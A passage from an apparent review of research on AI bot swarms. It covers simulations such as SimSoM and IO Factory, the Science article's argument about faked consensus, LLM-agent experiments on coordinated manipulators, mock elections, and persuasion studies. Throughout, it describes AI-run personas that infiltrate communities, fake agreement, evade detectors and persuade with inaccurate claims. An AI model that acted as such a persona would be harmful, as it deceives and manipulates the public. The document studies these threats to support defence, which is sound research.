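SimSoM also treats spreading as "simple contagion", in which each exposure to a message adds the same chance of a reshare. Some beliefs and behaviours seem to spread instead by "complex contagion", in which people act only after several of their contacts have. On the forum, twenty invented anglers who all praise the dam may have far more than twenty times the effect of one. If so, scattering followers at random wastes much of the effort, and an operator might do better to surround a small group. The finding that targeting is less harmful could then reverse.

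The fixed links between accounts are probably a smaller problem than feed ranking, since people are slow to unfollow. On a platform that recommends posts from strangers, an inauthentic account with no followers can still reach people, so infiltration may matter less than content that the ranking system favours. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that changes of this kind could affect the tactics differently. SimSoM fits a platform like Mastodon, where posts travel mainly from accounts to their followers, better than TikTok.

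Lou and colleagues defend their simple model by saying that it agrees with what researchers have seen on Twitter about the spread of good and bad information, which they take as a sign of a reasonable balance between realism and generality. In 2018, Shao and colleagues, a team that included Menczer, found that articles from low-credibility sources and fact-checking articles were about equally popular on Twitter. The same year, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral found that false news spread further than true news. Lou and colleagues could match the first finding with low infiltration and little deception, and the second with higher settings. They count this flexibility as a strength, but fitting both findings gives the model little support unless somebody measures the settings independently.

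Lou and colleagues also compared the model with data on amplification. On Twitter, the number of posts by likely humans that linked to a low-credibility article grew faster than the number by likely bots. The model showed the same pattern in a run with γ = 0.5. At that setting, each human in their standard network follows about 500 bots and three humans, which is unlike any platform. The match shows that bots can amplify content under the model's rules, but it provides little evidence about whether those rules describe Twitter.

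SimSoM is most useful for explaining how fake accounts with real followers can crowd a feed. This mechanism is believable, but the model's percentages are much less reliable.

### Later work with SimSoM

Two later studies relax some of these assumptions to answer different questions. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, used the same 10,006-account network to study how quickly platforms must remove illegal posts. They used nine days of Twitter activity from January 2023 to replace the equally active users with a mix in which most post little and a few post constantly. They also measured reach, the number of different users who see any illegal content, and impressions, the number of times users see it.

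Faster removal was much more effective. When the average delay before removal was under nine hours, illegal content fell by about 95 to 100% on every measure. With an average delay of one day, reach and impressions fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal had practically no effect on the amount of illegal content in circulation. From the platforms' own reports for 2024, the researchers estimated average delays of 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook and 286 for YouTube. The study does not include inauthentic accounts and still leaves out recommendations from outside a user's network. For the dam campaign, the results would mean that a post gets most of its reach in the first day or so, long before most moderators get to it.

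The 2026 simulator in *If It Looks Like a User* differs more from the original SimSoM. Its four developers, who all worked on the takedown study too, fitted it to 819,952 Italian posts and reshares about COVID-19 vaccines by 74,234 Twitter users. Simulated users now differ in how much they post and in the quality of what they share, and their feeds include trending posts from strangers. The developers describe the original as having very unequal user activity and uniform quality. This does not match the 2024 article, so they may have started from a later version of the code.

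The simulation closely matches the Italian data in its balance of posts and reshares and its distribution of quality. But the typical first reshare comes after nearly five hours in the simulation, compared with about six minutes on Twitter. The developers then banned the five worst spreaders of low-quality content and let the simulation continue. With their best method of choosing whom to ban, the improvement was about 21% smaller than predicted by deleting the same accounts from a finished record, because the remaining users reshared other poor sources instead.

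This is a better test against data than the 2024 model received, and it addresses the complaint that all users are alike. It does not test infiltration, because the low-quality content comes from ordinary members of the simulated population and the developers add no coordinated fake accounts whose followers they could vary.

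## The argument that AI swarms threaten democracy

SimSoM's simulated users have no opinions, so the simulation can't test whether swarms could steer what a public believes. The fullest case that they could is in the Science article, which relies on argument rather than new experiments. The authors cite 15 earlier works, including several by members of the team, describe what AI agents can do or may soon do, and infer the consequences for democracy.

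Schroeder and colleagues call these consequences "conditional claims that may materialize", especially where platforms reward engagement and coordinated messages from unclear sources. Some of the publicity was less careful. UBC's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026) said that the bots "can influence people's opinions on key political issues".

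### What counts as a swarm

Most of the five features that define a swarm in *Science*, such as real-time adaptation and minimal human oversight, are matters of degree, so it is hard to say whether a particular operation qualifies. In October 2026, Schroeder, Walulya and 13 co-authors tried to make the definition testable by sorting AI-assisted operations into four levels, illustrated here with the dam company.

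| Level | What the software does | On the anglers' forum |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or varies messages for people to post | An employee asks a chatbot for fifty versions of a pro-dam post |
| 2. Coordinated personas | Keeps up distinct identities under close human direction | The postman has a life story, but an employee decides when he speaks |
| 3. Adaptive campaign | Changes messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision | The accounts notice that posts on flood safety do better than posts on jobs, and switch |
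| 4. Goal-revising swarm | Also changes the campaign's intermediate aims | The accounts drop the dam for a year and work to get one of their own made moderator |

The definition in Science roughly fits the third level. Walulya and colleagues treat the fourth as speculative. They also exclude several things that headline writers might call a swarm, such as a flood of AI-written political posts or accounts that repost centrally written messages on a fixed schedule.

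### Five capabilities

Schroeder and colleagues say that five advances now matter for influence operations, and the evidence for them is uneven.

With better coordination, one operator could run thousands of personas that adapt to their surroundings and periodically synchronise with a central node. The authors cite work on populations of language models to suggest that such groups might also develop their own norms and then abandon them.

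Agents could also map a social network, pick out promising communities and win followers there with tailored appeals. The article cites the SimSoM paper only for this point. In the 2025 preprint, Schroeder and colleagues cited it for a sentence about tactics, which said that swarms would attract followers and post large amounts of appealing content. That sentence fits the paper better than the final wording, because Truong and colleagues compared tactics. The article's argument does not use SimSoM's own result, the fall in the quality of feeds.

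The third advance is human-like variety. Realistic photographs, local slang and irregular posting times could defeat detectors that look for accounts behaving too much alike. The authors support the claim about the writing itself well, citing research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by humans. But fluent text may still sound wrong to locals. Walulya and colleagues report that language models perform much worse in many African languages than in English, and they expect cultural errors to give some personas away. They add that the shortage of data behind this poor performance also weakens automated moderation in those languages, so a less common language offers only partial protection.

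Fourth, swarms "may become increasingly self-optimizing". An A/B test shows two versions of a message to different people and keeps the one that does better. With enough feedback, the authors write, swarms might run millions of small A/B tests. However, feedback is likely to be scarce because each test needs many readers. By a standard rule of thumb, reliably telling a 2.2% reply rate from a 2% one takes about 80,000 views of each version. Even telling 4% from 2% takes more than a thousand views of each, so the anglers' two thousand members would barely be enough for one test. Self-optimisation is therefore more plausible for a national campaign than for the small communities that the article describes as vulnerable.

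The last advance is constant presence. Agents don't tire, so they could stay in a community for years between elections, slowly changing how its members talk and what they regard as normal. Cheap computing makes it feasible to keep them there, but that doesn't show that slow exposure would change people in this way.

### The central argument

The main line of reasoning has four steps:

1. A group judges well when its members judge independently.
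2. People form their opinions partly from what their peers seem to think.
3. One operator can now pass for many peers.
4. One operator can therefore steer a group's opinion, and the group loses the independence that made its judgment valuable.

Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, put the weight on the loss of independence, which they say collapses "when one operator can speak through thousands of masks". The statistics behind the first step are sound. Suppose all two thousand anglers guess how many trout live in the river. If their errors are independent, the average guess will typically be about 45 times closer to the truth than a single angler's guess, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the anglers have all been reading the same posts, their errors will be correlated. For N people whose errors each have variance σ² and correlate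 at ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With a correlation of only 0.1, the average of two thousand guesses is no better than the average of ten independent ones.

This step has two limits. First, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge, real crowds have never been fully independent. Second, a public decision is only partly an estimate. Anglers who vote against the dam may be expressing what they want for the valley, in which case there is no correct answer to compare their average vote with.

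The second step is the most important, but neither version of the article cites a study for its key sentence. According to the preprint, citizens update their opinions on the basis of what peers seem to think, "not evidence". In Science this became "more than evidence". Marcus and colleagues say only that people update "partly based on social evidence". This last claim is the weakest of the three and the easiest to defend. It is all the argument needs, but it leaves open whether the effect is large enough to matter.

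It is reasonable to give a view more weight when more people express it. Suppose the newcomer to the forum starts with even odds on whether the dam would harm the fishing, and genuine anglers who post about it are right 60% of the time. One post that calls the dam harmless moves the odds to 1.5 to 1 in favor of that view, and twenty independent posts move them to 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. If a single operator wrote all twenty, and would have written them whatever the truth, they provide no evidence and the odds should stay even. The newcomer's only mistake is to assume that twenty different people wrote them.

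For the third step, the authors can point to research on convincing AI-written text and on agents with memory and planning. But none of it shows an operator running thousands of lasting personas among real people, and the authors write that an adversary "could" do so. The cost is also uncertain. Walulya and colleagues found that small models on ordinary computers could produce political messages cheaply, but they caution that this does not establish the cost of a whole campaign. An operator must still open the accounts, keep them from being suspended and find them an audience.

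The conclusion is therefore a projection that combines a sound statistical principle, a plausible claim about psychology and a forecast about technology. The article does not estimate the quantities that determine how far a swarm could shift opinion.

### Distrust, harassment and other harms

If the newcomer thinks there is a 1% chance that one operator controls all twenty accounts, her odds fall back to almost exactly even. Twenty honest anglers who are each right 60% of the time would all correctly call the dam harmless only about once in 27,000 times, while an operator's accounts can agree every time. A clever operator would plant a few doubters, which the definition of a swarm allows for by including varied tone. But the same reasoning applies when all twenty anglers are real, so a reader who has heard of swarms has grounds to dismiss genuine agreement.

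Schroeder and colleagues call something like this "epistemic vertigo". They expect some people to stop posting or retreat into private groups, and others to discredit real opponents by calling them bots. An operator might even welcome exposure, since it spreads the same confusion. Users and ranking systems could then fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Attention would shift to celebrities, politicians and big brands, and ordinary members would find it harder to be heard.

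Harassment requires the fewest assumptions, because the operator doesn't need to change anyone's opinion. Thousands of personas could abuse a journalist or a candidate in ways that look spontaneous, and the target might leave public life before anyone works out what happened.

Swarms could also target future language models by filling the web with invented discussion, which developers may then use as training data. This practice is known as "LLM grooming", and the authors believe the pro-Kremlin Pravda network already uses it.

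The most dramatic harm is to elections. Agents might try to discourage particular groups from voting, or spread doubts about electoral commissions and courts until the public accepts "emergency" measures such as a postponed vote. For such measures to be taken, the doubts must spread and lower confidence, people must then tolerate what they would otherwise reject, and somebody in power must want to act. The article gives no estimate for any of these conditions.

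Two of the predicted effects are also opposites. Swarms could create an appearance of agreement across political divides, or they could keep groups apart by giving each a different account of events. An operator might want either, depending on the campaign. Almost any change in public opinion would then fit the theory, unless investigators could also trace the change to particular accounts.

### From preprint to publication

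Maria Ressa joined the team between the preprint and the final text, bringing the number of authors from 21 to 22. The final text adds the five-part definition and the statements that the harms are conditional and that the impact of swarms "is not predetermined". The preprint described swarms creating an illusion of majority agreement "within days", but the published article gives no period. The final text also replaces the proposal for an observatory backed by the United Nations with one for a looser network of researchers and other organisations.

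The Science version is also more cautious about the Russian Twitter campaign of 2016, which had no detectable effect on opinions. The preprint attributed the campaign's limited reach to human labour, blunt messages and slow revision, and said that large language models "remove those caps". The Science version says that AI can help to overcome such limits, and it no longer attributes the result entirely to technical shortcomings.

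Most of these edits make the claims more modest, but the authors also cut from the final text two points that helped the sceptics and remain relevant. They had written that field experiments "still find modest, if any, attitude shifts", and had admitted that campaigns to teach the public about AI manipulation could themselves feed distrust.

### Why some researchers are less worried

In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier set out the general case against alarm in *Misinformation Reloaded?*, an essay in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They argued that false content was already plentiful and easy to produce, but most people saw little of it because they weren't looking for it. Those who consumed a lot of it mostly sought it out because it suited views they already held. Because demand limits consumption, they argued, a technology that increases supply changes little.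 They also doubted that tailored messages would persuade many more people, since the messages would still have to reach their targets and compete for attention. They warned that exaggerated fears could lower trust in accurate news.

Their argument predates the Science article and applies to only part of it. People may have to seek out a conspiracy website, but the anglers already visit their forum to read about water levels and flies, so a swarm that joins it reaches people who weren't looking for material about the dam. Limited demand is therefore weaker protection against fake peers than against fake news articles. Limited attention still matters, because members can scroll past the postman's posts as easily as anyone else's.

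SINTEF's *Researcher warns against the influence of malicious AI swarms* (2026) reports Schroeder's answer to the weak results of 2016. Operators then used scripts that repeated the same message and needed people to do the work, and they reached few users. "We think this has changed. Because now you can scale up," Schroeder says. This answers only part of the objection. The posts in 2016 went overwhelmingly to 1% of users, and more posts might have given the same people more to read. A swarm would have to reach different people, which again depends on whether its accounts can gain followers.

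The authors can reply to the objection that persuasion is hard by saying that a swarm need not win arguments. City St George's' *AI swarms could fake public consensus* describes the threat as "counterfeiting social proof and consensus". Someone who resists every argument for the dam may still keep quiet if everybody else seems to accept it. "Humans, generally speaking, are conformist," Kunst told Live Science in *Next-generation AI 'swarms' will invade social media by mimicking human behavior*. That is a reasonable starting point, but it does not show that people conform to strangers online as they do to neighbours whose opinion of them matters.

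Walulya and colleagues describe a way swarms could do harm with even less persuasion. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, against 74% worldwide, and radio was the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries. A swarm would at first reach mainly the people who are online. These include many journalists, officials and teachers, who pass on what they read and may mistake it for national opinion. The dam company could benefit in the same way, without changing any angler's mind, if a county planner looked at the forum, concluded that the anglers had no objection and approved the permit. This may be the most robust form of the argument, because it requires only that a few decision-makers treat online talk as a measure of public opinion.

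In *AI swarms and the myth of the online public square*, the blogger pixelraider replies to the essay by Marcus and colleagues. pixelraider accepts that swarms are real but objects that the essay assumes, without proof, that online discussion once reflected what people believed. The Science article partly anticipates this objection. It says that it is not starting from "an idealized public sphere", and it describes one that was already under strain. Its argument depends on people treating online talk as a guide to what others think, whether or not that talk is accurate. If most users have already stopped doing so, a synthetic consensus would do little to mislead them, and the blogger's objection would become serious.

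The authors concede that several trends could reduce the harm. People are growing more sceptical of unverified content, and some are turning to verified outlets or smaller communities. Platforms depend on engagement, so they have a reason to act if fake accounts begin to drive users away, though the authors expect them to keep the problem tolerable rather than eliminate it. The article presents the move to smaller groups as both a harm and a protection. Private groups can have better norms and more context, but their members meet fewer people who disagree with them.

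The concern about causing alarm is harder for the authors to answer, because a warning about swarms can itself teach people to distrust real majorities. Staying silent would also do harm if operators are already at work. Live Science notes that swarms would be difficult to detect and that nobody knows how far operators have already deployed them. A lack of confirmed cases therefore can't rule swarms out, which also makes the warning hard to test.

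### How many agents, and how much autonomy?

Schroeder and Kunst differ on how large a swarm needs to be. In the CXOTalk interview *How AI Swarms Weaponize Disinformation*, Schroeder suggested that a few very convincing agents might be enough. Kunst thought larger numbers would be more effective, because an apparent majority affects which views people regard as acceptable. This difference matters because the central argument is about simulated crowds. A few persuasive agents would threaten individuals but do less to fake a majority.

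Schroeder also said that it might be easier to win over one vulnerable person with a million followers than to win over the followers. In SimSoM, an operator with many links does less damage overall if it concentrates on influential users. The two claims are compatible because influential users in SimSoM never take up a cause, while Schroeder has in mind someone who does. The Science article also raises the possibility that agents could work at the edges of a network, because protests often start there. The authors have not settled where in a community a swarm would be most effective.

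Kunst told CXOTalk that producing thousands of realistic agents is no longer a challenge. The hard part is building a system that coordinates them efficiently and improves by itself, though ready-made software has made this easier too. Schroeder describes autonomy as a spectrum, from accounts that people control entirely to swarms that need no human at all. He would call a group of accounts a swarm even if a person still gave it occasional, high-level instructions.

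Walulya and colleagues expect mixed operations to come before fully autonomous swarms. In a mixed operation, software drafts messages, translates them and tests variations, while people supply judgment, local knowledge and established accounts. An influencer, an activist or an ordinary member then chooses a message, edits it and posts it under their own name. If the dam company paid a well-liked angler to do this, the account would belong to a real person with real friends, so it would not be inauthentic in the usual sense.

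## Simulations in which the accounts are language models

A simulation whose accounts are language models can include much of what SimSoM leaves out, such as conversation, memory and opinion. The program gives each account a short biography. At each step, it shows the model some posts from that account's feed, and the model picks an action, such as replying or following someone, and writes any text the action needs. Many of these programs also keep a record of what each account has seen and done and include it in later prompts, so an account can return to an argument from the week before.

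In these simulations, a manipulator is just another account with different instructions. It can answer objections and drop an argument that isn't working. Researchers can also ask every simulated citizen the same question before and after a campaign to measure changes in opinion instead of the content of a feed.

The results depend a good deal on how the simulation changes a citizen's opinion. Some researchers write a formula for how far a post moves its reader, so they assume the size of the effect. Others show the post to the language model and ask for the citizen's new opinion. The size of the effect then depends on the model, which may not react as a person would.

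### When a formula moves opinion

IO Factory, which Lukasz Olejnik, Schroeder and five colleagues published in August 2026, relies on a formula. Three of the seven also co-wrote the Science article. The program simulates a campaign in ten phases. The operators' accounts study the population and draft their narratives in private. They then build a presence, publish, share one another's material and join ordinary conversations. Finally, they step back while the material circulates. A separate manager program reads progress reports and sends the operators guidance but never posts.

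A post can affect a simulated civilian only if the civilian comes across it. Another language model, the judge, then rates the post, and the formula turns the rating into a change of opinion on a scale from 0 to 10:

change = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is how persuasive the judge finds the post, τ is the civilian's trust in the source, and u is how readily the civilian changes opinion. The factor r shrinks each time the civilian sees the same post again, and λ is a rate that the researchers choose for each topic. Finally, d is the direction of the post, and γ is the judge's confidence. With invented values of 0.5 for persuasiveness, 0.4 for trust, 0.01 for λ and 1 for everything else, a pro-dam post would move the civilian by 0.002 points. Moving the civilian by one point would take 500 different posts like it.

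In the main experiments, the researchers compared a run of 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators with a matched run that had no operators, and they repeated each pair 13 times. One campaign promoted trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and it moved their averages by 0.130 and 0.132 points more than in the matched runs. A separate campaign against trust in public institutions lowered the average by 0.336 points. In both campaigns, about half the civilians had some recorded interaction with an operator. A larger run, with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, tested only whether the software could handle that many accounts, so it provides no evidence about opinion.

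The direction of these results depends largely on the formula. If operators post material that the judge recognises as favouring their side, each exposure either moves a civilian's opinion toward that side or leaves it unchanged. A clumsy post praising Russia, for example, cannot make a civilian trust Russia less. Doubling λ would roughly double the shift, as long as few civilians reach the ends of the scale. The two campaigns differed in design, and 90% of the exposures that the judge rated changed an opinion in the institutions runs, against about 30% in the Russia runs. The results therefore don't show that trust in institutions is easier to damage than trust in Russia is to build.

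Olejnik, Schroeder and their co-authors present IO Factory as a way for researchers to trace any shift in the average during a campaign back to the posts, exposures and ratings behind it. They make no claim about real persuasion. On the anglers' forum, a researcher would know which of the postman's posts reached which members and what effect each post had.

The role of assumptions is even clearer in an earlier simulator, described in *Simulating Influence Dynamics with LLM Agents* (Nasim, Gilani and colleagues, 2025). It sets a language model that spreads misinformation against another that rebuts it. The simulated citizens follow a standard rule from opinion research. Two citizens influence each other only if their opinions are already within a set distance, and then their opinions move closer by a set proportion. Each of the two competing models scores the potency of its own messages, and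 that score determines how persuasive they are. The paper presents the tool but reports no numerical results.

### When the model reports the new opinion

Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, used a language model to update the accounts' opinions. At each step, one account wrote up to three sentences on a topic such as remote working, and the model returned a new opinion between 0 and 100 for every account that received the post. The researchers turned two, four or six accounts into manipulators by giving them the most extreme opinion on the side they already leaned towards and making them post more often. In the main experiments, the manipulators' opinions stayed fixed. The networks came from Reddit and Twitter, with an artificial one as a check, and each result is an average of ten runs.

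The researchers measured polarization as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0 when everybody agrees, whatever they agree on, and 1 when half the network is at each extreme. Even a few manipulators raised polarization considerably, and larger groups raised it faster and further. The effect often faded when other users could also sway the manipulators.

None of the defences fully solved the problem. The researchers assigned some users to post neutral views or to oppose whatever their neighbours thought. They also tried changes to the platform, such as mixing older posts into feeds, adding random links between users, and making readers skip half the posts from people with strong opinions. These measures generally reduced the damage but didn't bring polarization back to its level without manipulators. The users who opposed their neighbours could even raise polarization when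 there was no manipulation. Getting everybody to post more worked fairly well, because the manipulators no longer dominated the conversation.

Some of the result still comes from the researchers' settings. Each request to the model includes a stubbornness score for the reader, which the researchers drew from a bell curve, and an instruction that higher scores "limit movement". The score isn't based on the reasons a real angler might have for not changing his mind about a dam, such as a flooded field or a brother in the building trade.

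### Coordination without a script

The Science article's definition of a swarm also requires accounts that work together with little supervision. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, a paper for the 2026 Web Conference, tested how much organisation such accounts need. Ten operators promoted a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. In the first condition, the operators knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they discussed results every five steps, and another agent merged their proposals into a common plan. The researchers ran each condition three times.

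| Outcome | Goal only | Teammates known | Common plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Original posts with the campaign hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Ordinary users' re-shares per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary users' comments per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Diversity of the ordinary audience (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

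Orlando and colleagues stress that giving operators a list of teammates produced nearly as much coordination as regular planning. But even operators who knew only the goal directed 82% of their re-shares to other operators, who made up just nine of the 49 accounts each could re-share, so accounts with the same goal and hashtag apparently find each other without a list.

It is less clear how far the rest counts as "emergent". The paper's main text says that the operators received no explicit guidelines for coordination, but its appendix says that the teammate condition added "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, part of the rise from 82% to 96% may have occurred only because the models followed those instructions.

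Better coordination brought the operators more re-shares but not more comments or a more varied audience. Over 80% of sympathetic users took up the hashtag after ten or fewer exposures, while opponents needed many more. The researchers point out that using a hashtag doesn't mean supporting the campaign, and they did not measure beliefs. Ballon reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that the team later found consistent results with 500 agents. In the same article, Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, says that automated campaigns are "already technically possible". The experiment supports this for coordination among the accounts, but it had no moderators to evade or human audience to persuade.

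Coordination matters most if a message has more influence when it comes from many accounts. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) casts some doubt on this, at least for language models. In that simulation, agents vote on one another's posts, and the votes shape what they see next. When the agents saw a message equally often, several sources had no reliable advantage over one. The feed itself made the agents' vocabulary more alike. The paper limits its findings to the simulated system. If people behaved the same way, a swarm's influence would depend on how often they saw its message, and the twenty separate names on the anglers' forum would add little.

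### Mock elections

Researchers began using language models to simulate election interference slightly before the current debate about swarms. In *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024) connected simulated townspeople to a working server of the social network Mastodon. The town was about to elect a mayor, and the candidates were Bradley, who supported environmental rules and social programmes, and Bill, who supported tax breaks and jobs. Some runs had 20 agents and others had 100. The researchers polled all the agents every half hour of a simulated day.

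Without any manipulation, Bradley began well ahead, perhaps because the language model leans left, and his lead disappeared during the day. The researchers then gave one voter, Glenn, the goal of winning support for Bill by dishonest means. With 20 agents, Bradley's lead was gone within five polls, but with 100, Glenn made little difference. The researchers conclude that the number of manipulators probably has to grow with the community. This is plausible, but the paper describes only one run for each setting, and the lead also vanished without Glenn, so his effect is hard to distinguish from chance.

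*On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a much larger mock election, held in Australia in 2025. For four weeks, 108 student teams, each working for one of two presidential candidates, ran bots on an invented social network. The voters were 4,000 citizens run by language models, and simulated journalists wrote about what they saw on the network. Each team could run up to 40 bots, so the bots could outnumber the voters. The bots wrote 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything on the platform and more than 1,700 for every citizen.

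According to Mackey-Laws (2025), in *Inside the cyber competition that trains students*, the teams swung the result by almost two percentage points. That is a small effect for seven million posts, though teams on opposite sides would have cancelled out some of each other's work. Mackey-Laws does not explain what the organisers compared the result with. As in IO Factory, the organisers had also decided in advance how citizens could change their minds. After each interaction, a rule based on chance determined whether a citizen's opinions changed.

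The scoring shaped the students' tactics. Teams earned points for likes and reposts as well as for changed opinions. When a citizen's opinion changed, every team whose posts it had read since its last update got credit, whether or not those posts had contributed to the change. Most teams posted in bulk, but the winners took more care and targeted undecided voters. After the contest, half the students surveyed agreed that building a bot for the platform had been easy, but they were no more confident than before that they could spot one.

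### Infiltration and other tactics

None of these projects repeats SimSoM's comparison, in which infiltration did more damage than flooding or deception over the ranges tested. IO Factory compares a campaign with no campaign. Opinions on Russia and insects changed mostly while the operators were first publishing their material, and trust in institutions fell mostly later, while the operators were repeating and circulating it. The timing doesn't show which tactic is most effective, because the phases always come in the same order and the later ones build on the earlier ones.

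Orlando and colleagues varied what the operators knew, and followers mattered less on their platform. Half of the posts it recommended came at random from accounts the user didn't follow, so an operator could reach people without infiltration. In the Australian contest, likes from a team's own bots could push a post onto the platform's front page. Mackey-Laws quotes an organiser who said that when one of a particular team's bots posted, the team's 39 other bots would like the post within minutes. On platforms of this kind, false popularity can give bots some of the reach that they get from infiltration in SimSoM.

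Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues provide the closest parallel. They compared placing the manipulators at random users, at the users with the most connections, and at users who link distant parts of the network. Their most effective method spread the manipulators over several communities, choosing well-connected members who already shared the local leaning. In SimSoM, too, an operator with a large following did more damage by scattering that following than by concentrating it on hubs.

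The agreement goes no further than that. The manipulators in the polarization study were existing users who kept their followers, so it doesn't test how a stranger gets into a community. Its outcome measure, the variance of opinions, also favours the winning method, which deliberately planted extremists on both sides. Six manipulators who all leaned the same way might pull the whole network towards one extreme, and variance would then fall. The dam company wants the anglers to agree with it, and if they all did, polarization by this measure would be zero.

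### How simulated people differ from real ones

Accounts that share a language model may be much more alike than people are, even if their biographies differ. They may also be easier to persuade, since developers train these models to be helpful and agreeable. The studies of coordination, polarization and whole campaigns don't settle either question, because they leave the comparison with real data to later work.

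Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, show how particular a model's reaction to a crowd can be. They described to the model a social media user who wants to maximise engagement, showed it a post, and stated how many of the accounts the user follows supported the post. The model answered yes or no to sharing it. They made about two million requests for each of four posts, with 200 for each combination of the number of accounts followed and the number of supporters.

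When two of a user's ten contacts supported a post, the model shared it at most 1% of the time. When twenty of a hundred did, the same proportion, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The wording mattered most for users with few contacts. When one contact out of three supported a post on the right to own a gun, the model shared it 82% of the time. It shared the other posts, on migration and the police, at most 23% of the time.

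Small chances also add up. In the simulated networks, a user who declines a post decides again whenever another contact shares it. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the chances of sharing at each stage, the chance that the user has shared by stage m is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

If each contact with a reader has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of five contacts succeeds is 41%. An operator whose five invented anglers speak up one after another would get five attempts at the same reader.

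With these measured reactions, Baumann and Starnini could predict quite closely how posts would spread through networks of 1,000 language-model agents. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were badly wrong, mostly because they overestimated how easily posts spread. On a network with strong hubs, a post reached half the agents only if a minimum share of them, from 6% to 15% depending on the post, shared it at the start. Below that threshold, it spread little. SimSoM has no such threshold, because a single exposure can be enough for a user to reshare a post. If real users behaved more like the language-model agents, slightly enlarging a small swarm that had almost no effect might give it a large one.

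The evidence doesn't settle whether people do. Baumann and Starnini cite research on Skype in which, unlike in their model, the share of a person's contacts needed to win them over as a new user did not seem to depend on how many contacts they had. On Twitter, highly connected users are less likely to share any given message because so many messages compete for their attention. The simulated users considered one post at a time and had no memory, which made them predictable but also unlike anyone on the anglers' forum.

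Their experiment used one small model and one set of instructions, and other teams have found that the choice of model matters. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues saw the same broad trends with two OpenAI models and one from DeepSeek, but polarization grew at different speeds and to different levels. Olejnik, Schroeder and their co-authors found in trial runs of IO Factory that the choice of model could affect how specific the campaign's narratives were. Researchers also tend to use small or older models because they cost less, and these are well behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger model might write more persuasive propaganda, but it might also play a more sceptical citizen, so it isn't clear which way the results would change.

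### Why simulate attacks at all

Puelma Touzel and colleagues argue that society-scale experiments with manipulation are neither ethical nor practical. They write that people with bad intentions can try any method on the public, while researchers who want to build defences cannot. Simulation gives defenders a way to practise. IO Factory adds that the signs of a campaign may become clear only after it has ended.

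This is a good argument for simulating attacks on whole communities, where nobody could ask every member for consent. There are other ethical methods, since volunteers can agree to smaller experiments and investigators can study campaigns that have already happened. Unlike either method, simulation lets a researcher run the same campaign again with one defence added and see what changes. It can also supply test cases for detection software. Puelma Touzel and colleagues themselves say that simulations need to be used alongside theory and real-world evidence.

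An operator could use the same tools to rehearse an infiltration. Nasim and colleagues withheld their detailed prompts for that reason, while Orlando and colleagues released their code so that others could check the work. The risk is real but probably modest, because an operator who wants to know whether a community will talk to a particular persona can create the account and test this directly.

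## Experiments on whether apparent agreement changes minds

A company that wants the anglers to stop objecting to its dam could use persuasive accounts to argue with them one at a time, or it could make everyone else on the forum seem unconcerned about the dam. Researchers have tested the first method on tens of thousands of people, with fairly clear results. Warnings about synthetic consensus depend on the second method working, but the experiments on it are fewer, much smaller and mostly about something other than political opinion.

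### One AI and one person

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in Science that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Larger studies of political opinion followed. In a December 2025 Nature paper, Lin and colleagues found that brief chats moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as noted in Nature Asia (2025), so it isn't clear that the same would happen in a real campaign.

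*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed measurements, from three UK experiments with a total of 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. In the average condition, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

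Most of the persuasion came from statements that were, or looked like, facts. Models that made more checkable claims persuaded more, but they also tended to be less accurate. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, and nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. Personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points. The Science article on swarms puts some weight on tailored appeals. Tailoring may well help the invented postman make friends on the forum, but by these figures it would do little for his arguments about the dam.

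An operator wouldn't need the best model either. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model that can run on modest hardware and added a second model to pick the most promising of several draft replies. The small model then persuaded about as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including competitive debaters. The debaters in the table below had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

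| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters coached on the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
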